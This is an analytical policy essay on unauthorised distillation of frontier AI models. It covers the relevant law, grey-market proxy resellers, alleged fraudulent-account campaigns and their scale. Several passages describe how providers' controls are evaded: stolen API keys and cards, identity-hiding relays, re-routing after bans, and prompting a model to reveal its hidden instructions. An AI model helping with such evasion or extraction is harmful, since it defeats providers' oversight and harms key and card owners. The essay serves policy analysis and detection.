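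Arbitration is also usually private, so the public record gives an incomplete picture of which providers have taken action. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or MiniMax when it accused them in February 2026, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a similar dispute over licensed data that did reach court. Fastcase, a legal-research company, sued Alexi, which had licensed its data and then built a competing AI product. Fastcase alleges breach of contract and trade-secret misappropriation. Alexi denies any breach and says the agreement was never meant to stop it from using the data as source material for generative AI. The two companies disagree about whether the licence allowed this use, even though they had negotiated it.

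### Copyright in the replies

To prove copyright infringement, a provider must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied protected expression. The provider probably doesn't own a valid copyright in its model's replies, because US copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), where the applicant had listed a machine as the only author of an image. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt doesn't normally give a user enough control to count as the author of the result. The provider's engineers have an even weaker claim to authorship, because they don't choose the wording of any particular reply.

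The contracts create another obstacle, because OpenAI assigns any rights it has in the output to the user. Anthropic does the same "subject to Customer's compliance" with its terms, so it could argue that a customer who trained a rival never received the rights. But Anthropic assigns its rights only "if any" exist, and if it had none, this argument wouldn't help it.

Other countries may give copyright to more machine-made material without helping the provider. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a user owned the copyright in an image made with an AI model, because the user had chosen and repeatedly adjusted the prompts and settings. By the same reasoning, a distiller who carefully designed thousands of prompts would have a better claim to copyright in the replies than the provider.

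Even if a court found the replies protected, the distiller could argue fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The provider's best precedent is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. After Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, Ross built a legal search tool using training material bought from another company, which had drawn on Thomson Reuters' case summaries. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair-use defence, largely because Ross had used the summaries to build a competitor, and Ross appealed. The distiller could cite *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a California judge held in June 2025 that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use. If Anthropic were the provider, it would have to argue against a principle it had relied on in that case.

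### Trade secrets

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. To win a claim, the owner must also show that the defendant obtained, disclosed or used it wrongfully, for instance through theft, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. The Act specifically permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions, as when a car maker buys a rival's engine and takes it apart.

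Distillation resembles reverse engineering, since the distiller studies the product's behaviour without seeing its parameters. Individual replies are also hard to claim as trade secrets because any customer can obtain them, and Anthropic's terms classify outputs as the customer's confidential information. A provider could more plausibly claim trade secrecy for the reasoning traces it hides, or for the model's abilities as a whole.

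*Compulife v. Newman* offers some support for a claim over a whole collection, even when each item in it is public. Compulife kept a database of life-insurance premiums and let anyone look up individual quotes on its website. Competitors hired someone to run a program that requested every possible quote for two ZIP codes, more than 43 million. A trial judge found nothing wrong with collecting public quotes. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit disagreed, holding that taking enough of the quotes could amount to taking the database, and that using a program might be an improper means of collecting them even though looking them up by hand would not be. Compulife later won, and the appeals court upheld the result in 2024.

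A provider could similarly argue that any one reply is harmless to disclose but that millions of them reveal something it keeps secret. Compulife's secret, however, was a table, and the program copied part of it entry by entry. A language model contains no table of replies, and the student learns to imitate its behaviour, so a court would first have to accept that a general ability, such as skill at coding, is "information" that someone can own as a secret. The decision also doesn't bind courts in California, where the largest providers are based.

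Providers have tried to use contracts to get around the reverse-engineering exception in trade-secret law. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement banned reverse engineering and defined it to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". It isn't settled whether breaking such a promise makes reverse engineering wrongful under that law, because a customer who promises not to study a product hasn't necessarily promised to keep anything secret. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which strongly favours action against the Chinese companies, calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs can be trade secrets.

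In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical question-answering service, sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, alleging that Pathway had used a health professional's credentials to get access and then prompted the model to reveal its confidential instructions. Those instructions are a specific text that OpenEvidence kept hidden, so they fit the definition of a trade secret much more easily than a model's general abilities do.

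### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. A company can also sue under it, usually if it can show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Prosecutors and companies long argued that a person who used a computer for a forbidden purpose had exceeded their authorised access.

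The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. Department policy allowed searches only for police work, but the Court held that searching for a private purpose was not an offence under the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. Under the Court's test, a person either can or cannot access a system. The Canadian company opened an account in its own name, so its access was authorised, even though training a rival on the replies breaks its contract.

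In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a data company copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, held in 2022 that hiQ had probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the profiles were open to everyone. Proprietary models normally require an account, so a distiller can't rely on that part of the ruling. But a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ settled, accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on collecting LinkedIn's data.

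An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is more useful to providers. The court held that breaking a website's terms is not enough for liability, but that Power had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook expressly withdrew permission and blocked its connections. A distiller that keeps returning after the provider has banned its accounts is in much the same position as Power.

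The regional rules fall between these cases. In *Van Buren* the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorised, or whether a contract term can too. A company in China that defeats a block on Chinese connections has bypassed a technical barrier. A Singapore subsidiary that Anthropic excludes because of who owns it may have met no technical barrier, in which case its liability would depend on the question the Court left open.

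Just Security considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act a more direct fit than trade-secret law, because the February accusations involved fraudulent credentials. It also warns that the United States would struggle to enforce criminal charges against people in China. In a civil claim, a provider could probably recover the cost of investigating the intrusion but not the sales it lost to a better rival, because the Court in *Van Buren* understood "loss" as mainly technical harm, such as damage to files.

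### Whether a breach of terms should be the test

These uncertainties matter for policy because both bills would treat breach of a no-competing-models clause as sufficient for a "model extraction attack". In testimony to Congress in May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies went further and recommended making it a crime to intentionally distil a model in violation of terms of service. The critics of the House bill are right that these terms differ between companies and can change quickly. Anthropic can change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, and the same project could be lawful using DeepSeek's API but a breach of contract using Moonshot's.

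In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court gave a similar reason for reading the computer-access law narrowly. It warned that if breaking a computer-use policy were a crime, the law would cover a "breathtaking amount" of everyday activity, and criminal liability would depend on how a private party had worded its policy.

Supporters of the bills can answer that public law often depends on private permission. For example, a homeowner decides who may come in, and the state punishes trespassers. This argument works well for the bills' provisions on false credentials and evaded controls, which concern entry, but less well for the contract provision. That provision applies to paying customers whom the provider let in but who then used the service in a forbidden way. Most legal systems leave such disputes to civil suits.

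OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models' replies to build rival models, which raises a separate difficulty over competition. Buyers of most goods face no such limit, and a company that buys steel may normally use it to build a rival steelworks. The restriction also affects more customers each time a provider launches a new product, because more of them become its competitors. California law is unusually hostile to agreements that stop people from doing business, but in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) the state's Supreme Court held that restraints between businesses are void only if they harm competition more than they help it. A court would therefore look at a provider's market power, its reasons for the restriction and the alternatives open to customers.

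Anthropic gives two reasons on its help page for barring customers from training competing models on Claude's outputs. The first is safety, because a model trained this way doesn't carry over Claude's safeguards and Anthropic can't monitor how anyone uses it. The second is commercial, because these customers would be using Anthropic's investment to build direct rivals. Anthropic compares the restriction to the way other software companies protect their products. The safety reason partly explains why Anthropic treats a chatbot differently from a sentiment classifier, since a chatbot without safeguards can do more harm. Only the commercial reason explains why the contract's restriction depends on whether a model competes with Anthropic. Developers can still distil from DeepSeek's API or from open-weight models whose licences permit it, so the clauses don't shut them out of the market, but they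 do prevent them from training on the strongest models' outputs.

The Fudan essay's charge of hypocrisy rests on more than one case. Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion in September 2025, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, as Lichtenberg recounts. Reddit has sued Anthropic for allegedly collecting users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms, a claim similar to the one Anthropic would bring against a distiller. In December 2025 another group of writers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity over pirated books, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, responded to Anthropic's February accusations by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", as Just Security reports.

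Just Security answers that the cases are not equivalent. The distillers allegedly used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions, while authors can hold American AI companies responsible in American courts. It adds that the US government has a security interest in keeping American capabilities away from the Chinese military, whatever American companies have done. The settlement supports the point about courts, because the authors were paid. The security interest gives the government a reason to act against particular companies, but it has no bearing on whether breaking a contract term is wrong.

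Some of the accused companies are open to the same charge of inconsistency. Z.ai's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid using the service to train models that "directly or indirectly" compete with it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Code Community Guidelines* forbid users of its coding service to train other models on its outputs and describe distillation as going "beyond normal use". The joint advisory accuses both companies of distilling American models. DeepSeek permits distillation of its own models, so the charge of inconsistency does not apply to it.

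The *Bartz* case suggests a way to keep the criticism of Anthropic in proportion. The judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not, and the settlement was about the pirated copies. Applying the same distinction to distillation would put less weight on the fact that a company trained on another's outputs and more on how it obtained them. A breach of terms would still be good evidence that the provider hadn't given permission, but on its own it would be a weak basis for public sanctions.

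### Where US technology companies disagree

OpenAI and Anthropic have pressed hardest for government action, and other large American companies have resisted. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, also signed. According to Caixin Global, the signatories urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorised data collection. They described distillation as essential for testing and improving models, and wanted the government to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures instead of sweeping restrictions.

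The two camps have different commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so a student that copies one takes customers from them. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, Dell sells the servers that hold the chips, and Hugging Face depends on a steady supply of open models. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August and drew attention to its use of distillation throughout training. But their letter doesn't defend covert extraction. In practice, the two camps disagree over how broad a law should be, and the signatories have most reason to fear a rule that makes any breach of terms an attack.

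Microsoft has supported both sides of the dispute. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which warns against adversarial distillation, but it also signed Huang's letter. It also uses the controversy to sell its products. Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, promoted a new model, MAI-Thinking-1, at the company's 2026 Build conference as trained "with absolutely zero distillation".

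## Whether access was obtained by deception: false accounts and resellers

The Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distillation generally reach its models through proxy resellers. A proxy reseller passes a customer's requests to the provider through accounts the reseller controls and sends back the replies, so the provider sees those accounts but not the customer behind them. Chinese developers call these services transfer stations, and researchers also call them relays or shadow APIs. Most customers of these services have no connection to the accused companies, so anyone judging a case needs to understand the ordinary market.

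### The resale market

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) gives the fullest account of the market. Merchants obtain accounts in bulk, and a reseller pools them and takes payment in yuan from customers who include developers, companies and smaller resellers. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when a provider shuts down one reseller, the account merchants and customers remain and another reseller can soon take over.

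Many resellers are very small. One operator estimated that opening a reseller station costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $700), according to *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) in China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊). The same report mentions a factory worker who built a station by following tutorials and whose customers together paid thousands of yuan a day. An occupant of an office building in Beijing's university district told The Information, for *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and similar models. By contrast, Anthropic alleges that MiniMax, one of the accused developers, runs a reseller through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection and offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

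Qian lists the buyers as professors, students, technology workers, companies and hobbyists. Academic papers give some idea of how common the practice is. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 papers whose published code called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. They then searched for the same web addresses elsewhere and found 17 services used across 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where providers restrict access, such as China. Individuals who didn't disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

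Resellers usually charge 70–90% less than the official price, according to Qian. Lenhard (2026) tracked 49 resellers for *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, and the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94–98%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

Resellers can charge so little for several reasons. Some of their supply is fairly innocent, such as other people's unused quota or a flat-rate subscription that several customers share. Some comes from accounts opened with stolen cards, though Qian could not establish how much. Some resellers also save money by supplying a cheaper model than advertised, and some may earn more by selling customers' stored conversations.

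Regional bans create much of the demand, since developers in China can't buy Claude from Anthropic. Qian argues that each new control has created a new business in evading it, much as China's internet censorship created a market for software that gets around it. Low prices also attract customers. For *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access from 20 resellers and sent every request from the United States, where the official services were available. Ten resellers charged less than the provider. Ending the regional bans would shrink the market, but some customers would stay for the discount.

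### What Anthropic and the US agencies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. One proxy network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation with requests from unrelated customers, and had replaced each account that Anthropic banned with a new one.

The September post is more specific about the fraud. It describes false identities, fake or stolen credit cards, and stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software and determine who gets the bill. Many of the stolen credentials belonged to legitimate companies or individuals. The number of accounts varied widely between campaigns:

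| Company | Fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic | When |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in one pool, plus a second pool of unstated size | Campaign measured May–July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 5,380 | Over ten days |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 273 | Ten days in June 2026 |

After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. In an earlier letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic had put Alibaba's total at more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). The two figures may be compatible, because they cover different periods and the September post doesn't give the size of the second pool. Account totals are a poor measure of how serious a campaign was, because a provider that bans accounts quickly forces the other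 side to use more of them.

The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes a similar system. The agencies say that Chinese companies use transfer stations to get past geographic restrictions, send requests through services that automatically hide who the user is, and switch routes when a provider blocks them. The advisory's executive summary doesn't mention stolen cards or keys, the most serious part of Anthropic's account.

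In an experiment reported in *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) leaked one of their own OpenAI keys, and other people used it to generate 100 million tokens. This supports the general claim that stolen keys get used, though it doesn't show who uses them.

### Why deception is the strongest criterion

Deception is a better test than a breach of the terms of service because it is wrong whatever the contract says about training. Paying with a stolen card defrauds the cardholder or the bank, and using a stolen API key runs up its owner's bill. Both are also easier to check than a breach of the terms, since the cardholder or the key's owner can confirm the theft.

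Deception is also evidence that a company knew the provider would object. The Canadian company in the earlier example, which registered under its own name, could say it honestly believed its model didn't compete with the provider's. A company that opened hundreds of accounts under invented names would struggle to explain why it needed them if it thought the provider would approve.

A test based on deception also avoids much of the trouble with the two bills in Congress. It applies equally to a company in Delaware and one in Shanghai, and it depends much less on how each provider words its ban on competing models.

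Chinese authorities object to some of the same conduct. On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned the public about transfer stations, some of which it said passed off cheap models as expensive ones, sold users' data or planted malicious code. The warning concerned harm to Chinese users, not to American providers, but Shanghai police had also detained a station operator for 37 days for what the operator later wrote was the offence of illegally obtaining access to models. A Chinese criminal lawyer, Shao Shiwei, told 中国新闻周刊 that bypassing a foreign provider's access checks could count as intruding into a computer system under Chinese law. A Chinese official could therefore consistently call distillation a neutral technique and condemn the use of stolen keys for it.

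Some forms of deception are much worse than others, and a case that includes theft is much stronger than one that includes only a false location. Using stolen cards or keys harms people who never dealt with either company. A false name or location deceives only the provider, and a customer who gives a false location may still pay in full. An operator interviewed by the magazine drew a similar line, arguing that sharing one account among many users was legal but that registering accounts in bulk or using stolen card details was not. That operator's own business relied on sharing accounts, and the providers' terms prohibit reselling access, but the distinction is still sensible.

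### What a false account doesn't prove

A false account shows that someone evaded a rule, but not that anyone trained a model. Anthropic's September post describes several cases in which people used resold access for other purposes. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of dating apps, and the personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio deceived both Anthropic and its own users, but Anthropic doesn't accuse it of distillation. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

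Tracing an account to an AI developer doesn't show that it was used for distillation either, because AI developers also use models to write software. The joint advisory says that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for internal programming, and Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal systems. Both companies are also accused of distillation, so finding a false account at either one wouldn't by itself show which purpose it was used for.

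Distillers are harder to identify when they share a pool of false accounts with other customers. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool, for example, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Suppose a reseller has 5,000 false accounts and 2,000 customers, one of whom is distilling. Since every account is false, that fact doesn't help the provider tell the distiller from the other 1,999 customers. If the reseller spreads each customer's requests across the whole pool, a single account may carry a student's homework as well as the distiller's prompts. To identify the distiller, the provider needs evidence about the requests or about who sent them.

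For the same reason, a statement that a company "used 5,000 fraudulent accounts" could mean that the company opened the accounts itself or that it bought access from a reseller that did. In the second case the reseller lied to the provider, and the customer's guilt depends on what it knew. The price is some evidence of that. The operator quoted above thinks a price below a tenth of the official one almost always means an illicit source. A large AI developer paying 5% of the list price would struggle to claim that it suspected nothing, though a student might simply think it was a bargain.

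A false location shows that a user knew about a regional ban, but it is weak evidence that they knew of a rule against training. Anyone who uses Claude from mainland China has to hide where they are, or pay someone else to do it, whatever they want the model for. Regional bans also give a provider some control over who counts as deceptive. When Anthropic extended its restrictions to Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad in September 2025, companies that had been able to register honestly could continue only by concealing who owned them. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself, citing the cost of official access, its unavailability in some countries and the pressure on researchers to publish.

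Qian argues that the White House and Anthropic both wrongly treat proxies as something a few Chinese laboratories designed for extraction. Uren likewise calls distillation an offshoot of a larger grey market. They are right about the market as a whole, but Qian's criticism is a little unfair to Anthropic, which said in February that the laboratories were using commercial services with other customers. If Anthropic's later allegation about MiniMax's shell company is correct, at least one reseller does exist mainly to collect training data.

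A test based only on deception would miss some unauthorised distillation. Neither the openly registered Canadian company nor a developer that bought stored replies from a middleman lied to the provider.

### What the resellers' customers receive

Resellers also deceive their own customers by replacing the advertised model with another one. This matters in a distillation case, because a developer that paid for Claude's replies may have trained on a different model's. Three groups have measured the problem, each in a different way:

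| Study | Services tested | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 shadow APIs, 8 models on each | Which known model the replies most resembled | 11 of 24 model offerings failed |
| Lin and colleagues | 10 commercial gateways | Share of replies classified as the advertised model | For GPT-5, 13% to 97%, against 97% on the official API |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 relays | Accuracy on questions that cheaper models tend to miss | 9 of 20 differed from the official model |

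Zhang and colleagues sent each service a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those in a library of known models. On six test systems whose real models they knew, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At two of the three services, answers from "GPT-5" most closely matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Answers from the third service's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled those of a small Qwen model.

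The 11 failures probably overstate the amount of cheating. Two matched a larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and two matched a newer version, neither of which would save a dishonest seller money. The study also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a set of medical questions through Google's own API but about 37% through all three resellers. Qian cites this drop as evidence of model swapping, but the matching test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, so something other than a swap may have degraded the answers.

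Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, asked each gateway 55 questions five times. They trained a classifier to recognise models by features such as whether the answer was correct and how long the reasoning was. Nine of the ten gateways offered GPT-5. The classifier recognised fewer than half of the replies as GPT-5 at three of these gateways and more than 90% at four. Most gateways charged what their published prices implied, but one charged 63% more.

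In the most recent study, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it answered reliably and that cheaper models often got wrong, then asked each question five times through each reseller and through the official API. Seven of the ten cheap resellers gave measurably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The worst reseller answered 41% of the Claude questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API.

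When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 reseller-model combinations switched between passing and failing. Passing is also weak evidence of honesty. In simulations where a quarter of the answers came from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model related to Astra, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. The test also can't identify which model a reseller used, because hidden instructions can lower accuracy too. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests, which could mean that they had added hidden text or were miscounting.

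The rate of substitution across the whole market can't be estimated from these samples. Wu and colleagues included only services with an English interface that took credit cards or PayPal, so their sample leaves out much of what mainland Chinese customers use. Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services they identified, but Qian describes all 17 as audited.

A buyer can now check a reseller cheaply. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to make a simple choice many times, for instance to pick a number or a colour. Models have different habits when they do this, so the researchers compare how often each answer appears through the reseller and through the official API. Each of the five questions gives a p-value $p_j$, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two sources behaved identically. They combine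 the results with a method called the Cauchy combination test, which with equal weights is:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\big[(0.5 - p_j)\,\pi\big], \qquad p \approx 0.5 - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

The formula gives most weight to the smallest p-values. If four questions show nothing unusual ($p_j = 0.5$) and one gives 0.001, the combined value is about 0.005, which is still strong evidence of a difference. A check takes 250 requests and costs an estimated $0.003 to $0.048. It needs a sample of genuine replies for comparison. A customer in an unserved country can't collect one legitimately, but someone else could collect it once and share it. A change in the reseller's settings can make a genuine model fail the check.

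Substitution doesn't affect Anthropic's own figures, since Anthropic counts only requests that reached its models. But a company's internal record that it trained on Claude's replies isn't proof that it did, because the company may unknowingly have bought another model's replies. Similarly, Qian found datasets of supposed Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning on Hugging Face with no clear source, and a developer who trained on one of them may not have distilled Claude.

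## Whether the volume shows copying

Accusations of illicit distillation usually include a count of exchanges, which readers can easily take as proof if it is large. The White House, the joint advisory and Anthropic all make large scale part of what they condemn, but none of them gives a threshold. In February, Anthropic used "industrial-scale" for a group of campaigns that included DeepSeek's, which had 150,000 exchanges. In September, it used the same phrase for campaigns of up to 151 million exchanges, about a thousand times as many.

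### The published figures

Almost all the published counts come from Anthropic. The exception is Google, which in February 2026 described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). The June count comes from a letter about Alibaba that Anthropic sent to US lawmakers. Reuters saw the letter, and the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported on it. In it, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of targeting Claude's software engineering and agentic reasoning, the ability to carry out a task in many steps (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

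| Source | Accused | Exchanges | Period | Average per day | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026, via Uren | Not stated | 100,000 | Not stated | – | Not stated |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated | – | Part of about 24,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not stated | – | Hundreds |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated | – | Part of about 24,000 |
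| Anthropic's June 2026 letter, via The Standard | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April–5 June | 640,000 | Almost 25,000 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000, plus a second pool |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May–July | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Not stated |
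| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover very different lengths of time. Moonshot's September total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek sent requests more than three times as fast.

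The two Alibaba figures overlap by 36 days, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The first covers 45 days and the second about 92. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the first count fell within the overlap, about 122 million would remain for 6 June to the end of July, or 2.2 million a day. That is more than three times the earlier rate but below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports, so growth in the campaign could explain the whole difference. Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after writing its letter, dated 10 June, only five days after the first count ended.

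The joint advisory is not much of a check on these numbers. In its executive summary, the NSA, CISA and FBI attribute "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" to six companies since at least late 2024, but don't give a figure for each.

### Exchanges per account

A rate per account is easier to compare with ordinary use than a total. The most useful comparison is with coding agents, programs that use a model to work on software by reading files and running commands. The agent sends the model a new request after almost every action, so one instruction from a developer can produce many exchanges.

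*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 43 developers' use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex over about eight months. Each instruction led to 8.8 model calls on average, and each session to about 82. In 1% of sessions, the agent made more than 1,100 calls. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) analysed 54,170 calls that one heavy Claude Code user made in about four months.

| Traffic | Calculation | Exchanges per account or user per day |
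|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | 3 million ÷ 3,500 accounts | 860 |
| One heavy Claude Code user | 54,170 ÷ 120 days | 450 |
| Average developer in the study by Zhu and colleagues | 357,161 ÷ 43 developers ÷ 240 days | 35 |
| Alibaba, April–June | 28.8 million ÷ 25,000 accounts ÷ 45 days | 26 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 ÷ 1,500 accounts ÷ 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests | 300,000 ÷ 5,380 accounts ÷ 10 days | Under 6 |

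At its peak, an Alibaba account was about twice as busy as the account of a programmer who uses AI heavily, and a single long coding session can produce more calls than the Alibaba account sent in a day. Moonshot's accounts were less active than a developer who gives a coding agent one instruction a day. Anthropic alleges that the requests from these accounts came from Moonshot's own customers, and that Moonshot secretly forwarded them to Claude and passed back Claude's replies. It says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

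For the February campaigns, only an overall average is available. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, or roughly eight coding sessions, over a period Anthropic didn't give. Some accounts sent far more. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so its accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 each.

These comparisons assume that Anthropic counts every model call as an exchange. If it instead counts all the calls that follow one instruction as a single exchange, the campaigns were several times larger relative to ordinary coding than the table shows.

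The totals look less extraordinary when compared with how much a whole organisation might use Claude. The 43 developers made more than twice as many calls as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. A software company with 1,000 people who used Claude as heavily as Mason's user would make 13.5 million calls in 30 days, slightly more than MiniMax's total. Alibaba's average of 1.6 million calls a day would take about 3,600 such people, and a company of its size could plausibly employ that many programmers. Volume alone therefore can't rule out ordinary software work, even for the largest published campaign. Anthropic also has evidence about the requests themselves, and says that Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning traces and converted them into training data.

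### How little data distillation can need

A student model can learn a lot from far fewer exchanges than most of these campaigns collected. The reasoning model s1, released in early 2025, was fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to distill its own R1 model into several smaller ones.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) shows that small datasets are also enough for agentic skills. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. They kept the 2,322 attempts that another copy of Gemini judged successful and divided them into 16,353 training examples, one for each step. A small Qwen model trained on these examples matched a model three times its size on the main test. Google would have seen more than 16,353 exchanges, because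 Gemini also explored the sites, wrote the tasks, judged the attempts and made the 678 attempts that the researchers discarded.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) needed more data to cover a wider range of tasks. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on 100,000 recorded attempts at software and computer tasks. The resulting model was the best of its size and generation among models with public training data. Each attempt had at least five turns by the teacher, so the dataset contains at least 500,000 exchanges, about as many as Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi. The teacher was GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from Z.ai, so this was legitimate distillation.

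They also found that when they generated more attempts at the same tasks, the student's scores stopped improving somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 attempts. They then compared five teachers, using the same tasks and 10,000 attempts from each. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on the tests itself but produced the weakest student. Similarly, Lù and Reddy found that 22,707 training examples from Gemini 3 Flash produced a worse student than 16,353 from Gemini 3 Pro. Two campaigns of the same size can therefore have very different value to the company that runs them.

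Anthropic concludes from its own experiments that distillation can substantially improve a model's coding, reasoning and agentic skills with fewer exchanges than the campaigns in its September post collected, but it doesn't say how many fewer.

### Whether the campaigns were large

Some commentators think the published volumes are small by the standards of model training. After the February accusations, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were barely enough for a serious experiment and probably the work of a small team. He expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The examples above show that 150,000 exchanges can be enough to teach a small model a skill, but Lambert was writing about a leading developer, whose large models can already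 do most of what such a dataset would teach.

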